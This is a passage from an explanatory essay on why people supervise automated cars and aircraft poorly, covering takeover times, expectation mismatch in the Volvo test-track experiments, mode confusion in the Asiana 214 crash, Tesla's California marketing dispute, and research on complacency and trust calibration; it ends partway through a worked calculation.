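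A car has far fewer alarms than a refinery, but its driver can face a similar rise in demand within seconds. Airline crews can too, as on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The problem becomes worse when one person supervises several machines that need attention at the same time.

### The stages of a takeover

A takeover is the return of control from the automation to the human. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025) describes it as a process of searching the surroundings, forming a plan, choosing the best option and carrying it out. Before this process the driver has to notice that something is wrong, and after it the driver has to stabilise the car. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway while its driver reads a message, and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane ahead.

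The driver first has to notice the problem. At Level 3 the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the dashboard. At Level 2 there may be no request, and the driver has to notice the problem without one. Noticing a large hazard directly ahead may not take long. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which people sat in a stationary vehicle and worked on visual tasks of various lengths before a road scene appeared. The time they had spent looking away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. However, they only had to press a button and did not have to decide how to respond to the hazard.

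The driver then has to look in more than one place, because the obstacle is ahead but an escape route may depend on what is behind and alongside. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, showed participants short simulated videos of traffic and tracked their eyes. In the shortest clips, of one second, a hazard ahead kept participants from checking the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the surrounding traffic.

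Understanding the traffic takes longer than seeing the hazard. In another of Lu's experiments, 34 people watched video clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the other vehicles had been, and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their knowledge of how many cars were present improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. A driver may not need such a complete picture to avoid one stationary vehicle, but may still be thinking about the message, whereas Lu's participants gave the video their full attention from the start.

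Next, the driver has to decide what to do. Lu asked 32 participants to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and leaving the automation in control. In dangerous scenes, only 75 percent of their decisions were correct, even when they had nine seconds to watch. Other traffic makes the choice harder because it removes some of the options. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) cites a 2016 experiment by Gold and colleagues in which traffic made takeovers slower and worse.

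Acting means moving the hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal, then steering or braking. A driver can begin this before understanding the situation, so the stages overlap. Lu cites work by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, who found that drivers could grab the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still impaired.

Finally, the driver has to stabilise the car. A hard swerve that avoids the obstacle can send the car towards the next lane, so the driver must straighten it, check for other vehicles and settle at a suitable speed. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report that drivers with little time tend to overreact, which can itself endanger them.

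If drivers struggle because they have to do all this at once, doing some of it earlier should help. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. In one condition, the car asked drivers to start watching the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing, and asked them to take over only if pedestrians stepped out, about five seconds before a collision. In the other, drivers received only the takeover request. When drivers had the earlier request, they looked at the road, performed better when they had to take over and reported a lower workload. This supports the overload view, because the emergency was the same in both conditions and drivers handled it better when they had already started watching the road.

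### How long drivers take

In a well-known 2013 simulator experiment, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before they had to take over. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. A quick response can therefore mean that the driver had no time to look around.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control in non-emergency takeovers, as cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). The slowest drivers had no reason to hurry and might have been able to respond sooner, but the range shows how much drivers differ when they can set their own pace.

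In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that takeover time depended on the urgency of the situation and on whether the car made its request by sight, sound or touch, among other factors. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 published takeover cases in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

The table shows how far a car travels in some of these times at a steady 70 mph.

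| Time | Distance at 70 mph | What the time represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 85 m | Average takeover time across the 520 cases |
| 5 s | 156 m | Shorter warning in the 2013 experiment |
| 7 s | 219 m | Longer warning in the 2013 experiment |
| 12 s | 375 m | Upper end of the range in which awareness of traffic levelled off in Lu's study |
| 25.7 s | 804 m | Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study |

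An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to whether a five-second warning is long enough for the drivers most likely to crash. Takeover times are right-skewed, so most drivers respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. If nine drivers take 2.5 seconds and a tenth takes 8, their average is about 3 seconds, but the tenth driver has still not acted when a five-second warning runs out.

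Smaller differences in braking time can matter too. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph alerts the driver to take over 156 metres before a stationary vehicle, and keeps its speed until the driver brakes. Hard braking on a dry road can stop the car in about 63 metres. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds has 71 metres left and can stop in time. A driver who takes 4 seconds has 31 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 50 mph. With a seven-second warning, the slower driver would have had 94 metres and could have stopped.

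Many real systems would slow down while waiting for the driver, which would improve these figures. The calculation also assumes that both drivers brake as hard as possible from the first instant, which few people do.

Earlier warnings help up to a point, after which extra time adds little. Liang and colleagues found that drivers who have more time tend to take longer but perform better. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. And a car can give a warning only if it can detect the problem in advance, so longer warnings can only partly resolve whether to allow Level 3 at all.

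Some cars give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their automation. In three scenarios, one of the cars drifted out of its lane. On average, its request for the driver to take over came 0.56 seconds before it left the lane. The other car gave 0.47 seconds of warning. A driver who relied on the request and took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have been out of the lane for more than two seconds before doing anything.

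### When the driver has regained control

Liang and colleagues explain that the international standard measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving, but that researchers interpret this start in two ways. Some count the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others count the first conscious attempt to control the car, which they usually identify by a threshold, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down.

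The choice of measure affects the results. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who measures only that movement could conclude that a complicated emergency is no harder than a simple one. The stricter measure records only that the driver starts to steer or brake, so steering 2 degrees in the wrong direction would still count. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, including how hard the driver brakes, how well they keep their lane and how close they come to a collision.

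Wang and Zhou examined the last of these on real roads. They collected video and vehicle data from 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. About two-thirds of the recordings came from cars running the manufacturer's own automation, and the rest from cars running openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can install themselves. They then excluded takeovers in which the driver was planning to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. This left 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the same lane.

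They measured danger by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 40-metre gap that shrinks by 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

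Some of this delay is unavoidable. People often take over because the gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes have slowed the car enough. An experiment that stops measuring when the driver first touches the pedal will therefore often miss the most dangerous moment. The result does not show that the drivers braked badly or that the automation would have done better.

The recorded takeovers also begin differently from most laboratory ones. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation disengaged 65.6 percent of the time. The time between a request and a response would therefore be a poor measure of how these drivers performed. It matters more when they noticed the problem and how long they waited before acting.

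## The third explanation: supervisors expect the wrong thing

The third explanation is that people supervise badly because they have a wrong idea of what the automation will do. A driver can be wide awake, looking at the road and able to brake in time, and still hit a stationary object because they think the car is about to avoid it. Having too little or too much to do doesn't fully account for this.

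That idea comes from the supervisor's mental model, their understanding of what the automation does, can do and cannot do. An expectation mismatch is a gap between what the supervisor predicts the automation will do and what it does. Predictions matter because much of a supervisor's job is deciding when to leave the automation alone, a decision McLeod faced when his car approached slow traffic in Glasgow.

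### How a mental model forms

Drivers begin to form a mental model of a system before they first use it. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) identifies dealers, owner's manuals, news articles and online videos as sources. Some of the other sources contradict the manual. Russell and colleagues found articles that called Tesla's Autopilot "self-driving", although its driver must supervise it, and a video of a driver playing cards with the system on. The car's interface also shapes the model, but the information it gives is often incomplete. A dashboard symbol may show that the automation is on without showing whether it has detected the lorry ahead.

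Once people start driving, they also learn from what the car does. In a 2012 simulator experiment that Russell and colleagues describe, Itoh found that some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a stopped vehicle, which it could not do. He suggested that they had often seen it brake behind vehicles that were slowing to a stop, and so expected it to brake for vehicles that were already stationary.

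Long trouble-free use can strengthen a belief like this even in someone who reasons well. Suppose a new driver thinks these descriptions of the car are equally likely:

- It brakes for everything in its lane.
- It always brakes for moving vehicles but never for stationary ones.
- It brakes for moving vehicles nine times out of ten and never for stationary ones.

The car then brakes correctly behind 50 moving vehicles. The unreliable car would have about a 0.5 percent chance of doing this (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times), so the driver can almost rule it out. The other two descriptions are now about 50 percent likely each. The driver's confidence that the car will brake for a stationary vehicle has risen from 33 to 50 percent, although they have never seen it approach one.

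Accurate instructions can correct the belief, but people have to remember them. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers a correct, an idealised or an overly pessimistic description of adaptive cruise control. With experience, the drivers' mental models moved towards how the system really worked. However, drivers tended to forget limits that they had read about but never encountered, so the rarest failures are the ones they are most likely to forget.

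A supervisor with a poor mental model may expect the automation to act when it will not, as Itoh's drivers did. They may also be wrong about which mode it is in, for example by thinking that the car is steering when only the cruise control is on. In both cases, a hazard may arise that neither the person nor the machine deals with. The automation can also do something the supervisor did not predict, such as braking on an empty road. Repeated surprises may lead them to distrust the automation and stop using it, even where it works well.

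### The Volvo test-track experiments

The best-known evidence for expectation mismatch comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In this study, 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving each supervised a car for 30 minutes on a rural test track in Sweden. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, and it steered and kept its distance almost perfectly.

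The lead vehicle then swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant was about three seconds away from the object. They could have seen it earlier, when it was visible for a few seconds on a curve before the lead vehicle hid it again.

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments, with more instruction and stronger reminders each time.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Response of the car | Outcome |
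|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car can drive itself for the whole trip, but supervise it | None | Braked for the inflatable car | 6 drivers steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | Did not react to the bag | 5 drivers crashed |
| 3 | 60 | Half-hour class with videos, explaining that the car does not detect objects on the road | To look at the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | Did not react to the bag or the inflatable car | 16 drivers crashed |

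In the first experiment, many participants barely supervised the car. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one looked away for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The underload view would predict this on a long, uneventful drive.

The reminders largely solved that problem. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds or reported extreme sleepiness. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) in the second and third experiments hit the obstacle. The crash rate did not differ significantly between the groups, but each group had only 15 or 16 drivers, so the experiments could have detected only a very large difference.

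Participants in the second experiment had also seen the automation fail. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that the drivers had regained their trust in the automation by then.

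### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Drivers crashed even when they were looking at the road, so looking elsewhere cannot be the only cause. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed videos of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds before reaching the obstacle. One driver who hit the bag reported having almost steered, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

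Holding the wheel did not help either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who were told to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the other 30. Both groups began steering at about the same time. Pipkorn and colleagues limit this conclusion to obstacles in the lane. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel may be able to correct it by reflex.

Where drivers looked still mattered somewhat. In the third experiment, 38 percent of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the half hour before the obstacle appeared and linked crashing with looking at the road too little, staring at it too fixedly and responding slowly to reminders. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too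 little. They may have looked away because they trusted the car, in which case where they looked depended partly on what they expected.

Inattentional blindness may also have contributed. In the second and third experiments, 10 of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not perceived the object before the lead vehicle moved aside, although their eyes had been pointing towards it while it was visible. Mind-wandering could explain this just as well as a wrong prediction. Victor and colleagues think the drivers were paying attention but predicted wrongly, though they say this needs testing. The experiments therefore show that keeping your eyes on the road isn't enough to prevent a crash, but inattention could still be part of the explanation.

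### What the drivers did before the crash

Pipkorn and colleagues recorded when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They compared these times with the drivers' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between did.

| | High trust | Low trust |
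|---|---|---|
| First look of surprise | 7.6 s before the obstacle | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, for drivers not already holding it | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

These are median times. The two groups showed surprise at about the same moment, but the drivers with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. Their delay looks more like waiting for the car to act than being less alert, since less alert drivers should also have shown surprise later.

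Pipkorn and colleagues explain the wait with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and acts to reduce any error in its predictions. As a driver approaches an obstacle, its image grows larger. A driver who expects no help treats this growth as an error straight away and steers. One who expects the car to brake has already allowed for some growth, so the error takes longer to become large enough to prompt action.

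This doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle. These 25 appeared to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that drivers who avoided the obstacle may have kept predicting how the scene ahead would change, while those who crashed were monitoring the trip only in a general way. If so, both a wrong expectation and reduced attention contributed to the crashes.

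### Inferring expectations after a crash

Much of this evidence depends on what drivers said afterwards. In interviews that Gustavsson and colleagues reported in 2018, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. But drivers who have just hit an obstacle in front of two researchers have a reason to blame the car, and they may also misremember what they were thinking. If researchers infer the expectation from the crash and then use it to explain the crash, their reasoning is circular.

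Pipkorn and colleagues accept part of this objection. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings, and the link between trust and crashing is only an association. Some drivers also said they were in a controlled test and hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. They may have judged the experiment accurately without misunderstanding the car.

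The objection is weaker when researchers create the expectation before the failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler varied drivers' trust by changing how they introduced the automation. Higher trust led to more collisions. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which some drivers used adaptive cruise control and others used ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. When the adaptive system failed without alerting its users as the vehicle ahead braked, they braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

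Wrong expectations can delay a driver's response, but other factors can too. Lee and colleagues found that participants were slow to respond even though they knew the automation could not detect hazards.

### The Virginia Tech training study

Russell and colleagues, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, tested expectations by giving some drivers misleading training. They modified a car to steer at two levels. At the high level it stayed centred in the lane and handled most curves. At the low level it wandered between the lane markings and needed help with curves. They trained 96 people to expect one level or the other, and for half of them the training did not match the car. They told the high-expectation group that it might need to intervene "in rare circumstances", and the low-expectation group that it would probably need to.

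Participants drove 36 miles on public roads and then made repeated runs on a test track at 40 mph. On different runs they texted, watched a video or only drove. On the seventh run, without warning, either the car drifted over the edge of its lane or the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a slow vehicle. A safety driver in the back had a second steering wheel, which the participants did not know about.

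The training changed how people supervised. On public roads, drivers with high expectations had 3.1 times the odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of the time, whichever version of the steering they had. For example, if a quarter of drivers with low expectations did this, about half of those with high expectations would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Drivers with high expectations were also more likely to have their hands off the wheel just before the surprise.

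But training made no significant difference to how long the surprise event lasted. This seems to count against the idea that expectations cause crashes, although the experiment was a weak test of it. By the time of the surprise, participants had used the real system for more than 45 minutes and had probably revised what they had learned in training. Whichever version of the training they received, they had also been told that the steering had limits.

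The adaptive cruise control could also handle the slow vehicle. Several drivers watched it without braking and later said they wanted to "see what the car would do". The car slowed down, as they had predicted. In the Volvo experiments, the same behaviour ended in a crash. An observer who saw only the driver could not have told these cases apart.

After the surprise, participants kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away from the road less, but their ratings of trust did not fall significantly. A trust questionnaire may therefore miss a change in how people supervise.

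### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with the computers that manage a flight. They used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. In a 1994 simulator study, they designed a flight to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system. The pilots could operate it in ordinary conditions, but they had gaps in their understanding that could affect them in unusual situations when they had little time.

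Sarter and Woods linked many of these surprises to modes. A cockpit computer has many modes, and the same control can do different things in each. The computer can also change mode without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or when the pilot changes a different setting. The only sign of the change may be a few letters on a display. The pilot has to know what each mode does and what triggers a change, and notice when one happens.

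The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows how these problems can combine. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The ground equipment that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, events then unfolded as follows:

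1. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he intended to use to descend faster. The crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began to climb.
2. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD. In that mode it left the levers where they were and did not control the speed.
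3. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still protect the aircraft's speed. Neither he nor the other two pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.
4. At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots. With the engines still at idle, it kept slowing.
5. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away.

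The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot's expectation was reasonable for most of the modes he used, because the autothrottle usually did maintain speed. The investigators said the system's complexity, and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and the airline's training, made a mode error more likely. But they also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and responding late, and listed fatigue as a contributing factor. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and a wrong mental model can explain why the pilots saw less need to check it, but we cannot tell from the accident how much each factor contributed.

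Drivers face a simpler version of this problem. In a 2016 simulator study that Russell and colleagues describe, Banks and Stanton found that drivers relied on the display to tell whether they or the car was in control, but the display confused them. Nearly a quarter failed to regain control after the car prompted them to.

A driver may also change modes by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user says it is hard to avoid switching off Autopilot when nudging the wheel so the car detects their hands. A driver who misses the change may think the car is still steering.

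The risk is greater in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3. The road and the driver's seat look the same in both, but the driver may look away only at Level 3. Kim and Karlsson had 16 people experience both levels on a public highway in a car that simulated them, with two different interfaces. They argue that drivers' perceptions and expectations affect how they understand and use each mode, so misuse is not only a problem of interface design.

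### From surprise to disuse

Some surprises lead people to use automation less. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving system. Users said they switched the automation off when they expected it to fail or saw it behave unnaturally. Switching it off in these cases is often what a Level 2 driver should do. Researchers call it disuse when people avoid automation that would have helped them.

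Whether a surprise reduces trust may depend on whether the person can see a reason for it. Russell and colleagues describe a 2007 simulator study in which Lees and Lee compared two kinds of mistaken collision warning. Some warnings responded to a real but harmless event on the road, while others had no visible cause. Drivers trusted a system that gave many warnings of the first kind as much as one that gave only correct warnings, but warnings without a visible cause reduced their trust.

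Failures are also easier to handle when supervisors can anticipate them. For *Driver Gaze Behaviour Before Predictable and Unpredictable Automation Failures*, DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations that the automation could not handle. These drivers looked at the road more before failures with visible cues than before failures without them, and took control about half a second sooner. All the drivers received the training, so the study shows that cues help people who understand them, but not how much the training helped. DeGuzman and colleagues point out that a predictable failure becomes unpredictable for a driver who does not know the system's limits.

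### Product names and the California case

A product name can shape expectations before a person has used the system or read anything about it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the manufacturers. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the others, including General Motors' Super Cruise, which was designed for hands-free driving.

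Some respondents must already have heard of Autopilot, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name. A 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this by inventing names. Some people were told about a system called AutonoDrive, and others were told the same system was called DriveAssist. The AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system could do more than the DriveAssist group did. But the AutonoDrive briefing also emphasized the system's benefits more, so the name may not have caused the whole difference. Neither study shows that a system's name causes crashes, and experience with the car may correct a false impression or strengthen it.

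California regulators were able to act against Tesla's names without proving that they affected crashes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating in 2021, and an administrative law judge heard the case in 2025. On 16 December, the DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted the judge's conclusion that Tesla had used "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing.

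The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to make clear that the driver must supervise.

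Tesla is also contesting the ruling in court. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) dates Tesla's lawsuit to 13 February, four days before the DMV's announcement. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla says the ruling unfairly and baselessly portrays it as a fraud. Electrek reports that Tesla also argues the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The lawsuit was still unresolved in late February 2026.

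## The fourth explanation: over-reliance is learned, and often reasonable

A driver can fully understand a partly automated car's limits and still check it too rarely. The fourth explanation is that people have limited attention and learn to give less of it to whatever has proved reliable. After thousands of miles of correct steering, drivers rarely learn anything new by looking at the road again, but they usually do by looking at their phones.

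Over-reliance means depending on automation more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures require. Both definitions compare a person's behaviour with a standard, and researchers disagree about how to set that standard.

This kind of learning is useful in most of life. Drivers don't inspect a bridge before crossing it, and a person who kept checking everything that had never failed would get little else done. But a supervisor is there to catch the rare failure, and this habit makes them more likely to miss it.

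In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) asked drivers about their own habits. Of the roughly 640 who answered these questions, 89 percent agreed that they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and 88 percent said they monitored it most of the time. Yet more of them reported texting, eating and looking at the landscape with the automation on than when driving manually. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through Tesla owners' groups and a Toyota staff mailing list. Drivers who monitor the car too rarely may also not realize that they do.

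### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

In the main experiment, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, managed fuel by switching pumps on and off, and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine detected and corrected most malfunctions on the gauges, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

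The researchers varied how many malfunctions the routine caught. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. Reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

Participants detected 82 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability kept changing, compared with 33 percent when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

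In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability of the routine. They had the least to do, so if boredom had caused the poor results in the main experiment, they should have done even worse. Parasuraman and colleagues instead found evidence that people missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention. Participants could concentrate on their manual tasks when the automation's reliability was constant, but when it varied, they stayed aware that it could get worse.

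The result does not show that boredom is harmless on a quiet motorway. Even at high reliability, the routine missed 12 malfunctions an hour, so participants had far more to find than a driver does. A Level 2 driver also has only one official task, so only activities the driver chooses, such as reading messages, compete for attention.

Not all of the reliance was reasonable. Participants whose routine had a constant low reliability, missing 7 of every 16 malfunctions, did about as badly as those whose routine had a constant high reliability. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. People seem to rely less on less reliable automation, but they don't reduce their reliance enough.

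### Calibrated trust

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms for describing what goes wrong between people and automation. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, by failing to monitor it or by accepting its decisions uncritically. "Disuse" is avoiding helpful automation, often after too many false alarms. "Abuse" is automating a function without proper regard for the people who must work with the result.

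Designers and managers commit abuse, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse. A driver who stops watching the road is misusing a Level 2 car. But if few people can do the job the manufacturer gave that driver, the manufacturer made the earlier mistake. Bainbridge similarly complained that operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not automate.

Misuse and disuse suggest that people need the right amount of trust in automation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A driver may trust a car's automation and still watch it, or distrust it and switch it on because they are tired.

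Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A driver whose trust has poor resolution trusts a car that fails every month about as much as one that fails every ten years. Specificity is how far trust distinguishes between parts of a system or occasions. A driver whose trust has high specificity might trust the lane-keeping more than the braking, and trust both less in heavy rain.

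Drivers cannot easily learn from experience how much to trust a car that rarely fails. Suppose a car fails at random, once in 10,000 miles on average. The chance of driving 30,000 miles without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would therefore need two and a half trouble-free years to be fairly sure that the car fails less often than that. The driver would need 25 trouble-free years to be equally sure that it fails less than once in 100,000 miles, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

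Better-calibrated trust might not make drivers watch the road either. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 people using Level 3 automation, found that those with higher trust looked more at the displays inside the car, which Level 3 allows. A Level 2 driver who correctly believes that the car almost never fails has much the same reason to look away, but is supposed to keep watching the road.

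### How a more reliable car can crash more often

Improving the automation can make the combination of car and driver more dangerous. The following figures are invented to show how. Assume that every failure the driver misses causes a crash and that every failure the driver catches does not. Then:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures missed

Suppose a system fails once every 10,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of the failures, which leads to one crash per million miles. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, so it fails once every 100,000 miles. If the driver, now used to a car that rarely needs help, misses 20 percent of the failures, the crash rate doubles to one per 500,000 miles.

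| Miles between failures | Failures missed | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The break-even miss rate is 10 percent. In general, if failures become ten times rarer, the driver can miss ten times as large a share of them before crashes increase.

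The possible harm is also limited, because nobody can miss more than 100 percent of failures. A driver who already missed more than 10 percent cannot have more crashes after the system becomes ten times more reliable. The last row of the table shows that once the system fails less than once in a million miles, it is safer than the original even if nobody watches it. The dangerous systems are those that fail too rarely to keep the driver alert but too often to be safe without one.

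It is much harder to establish whether real miss rates rise this steeply. At 60 mph, a car takes nearly 1,700 hours to cover 100,000 miles, so experimenters have to make the automation fail far sooner than it would on the road. The 28 percent crash rate in the later Volvo experiments shows that a miss rate above 20 percent is possible, at least for a kind of failure the driver has never encountered. But testing the argument requires comparing more and less reliable cars, which these experiments did not do.

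Drivers would not discover the problem themselves. At 12,000 miles a year, one crash per million miles is one every 83 years, and one per 500,000 miles is one every 42 years. Most people would have no crash at either rate and would conclude that they had been watching closely enough.

### When is a missed failure complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure is evidence of complacency only if the person was looking less often than an optimal observer would. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. Fatal crashes in 2024, in which drivers using Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, ran into stopped vehicles, therefore don't by themselves show that the drivers were complacent.

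Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They consider this undesirable because the system's design may be at fault.

To apply their test, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal observer would look. Engineers have a rule for a continuously moving gauge. If the fastest part of the movement repeats *W* times a second, an observer needs to look at least 2*W* times a second to reconstruct the movement. A pointer that swings back and forth no faster than once every ten seconds therefore needs a look at least every five seconds. John Senders used this rule in the 1950s and 1960s to predict how people divide their gaze among dials.

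An automation failure is different, because the display may show nothing for months and then change suddenly. Here the best rate depends on the cost of looking and the cost of delay. Take another invented case, in which a plant operator spends one unit of effort on each look at a display. Problems arise at random, once every 1,000 seconds on average, and each second of delay in noticing one costs 20 units. An operator who looks every *T* seconds will notice a problem after *T*/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second is:

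1/*T* + (1/1,000) × 20 × *T*/2 = 1/*T* + *T*/100

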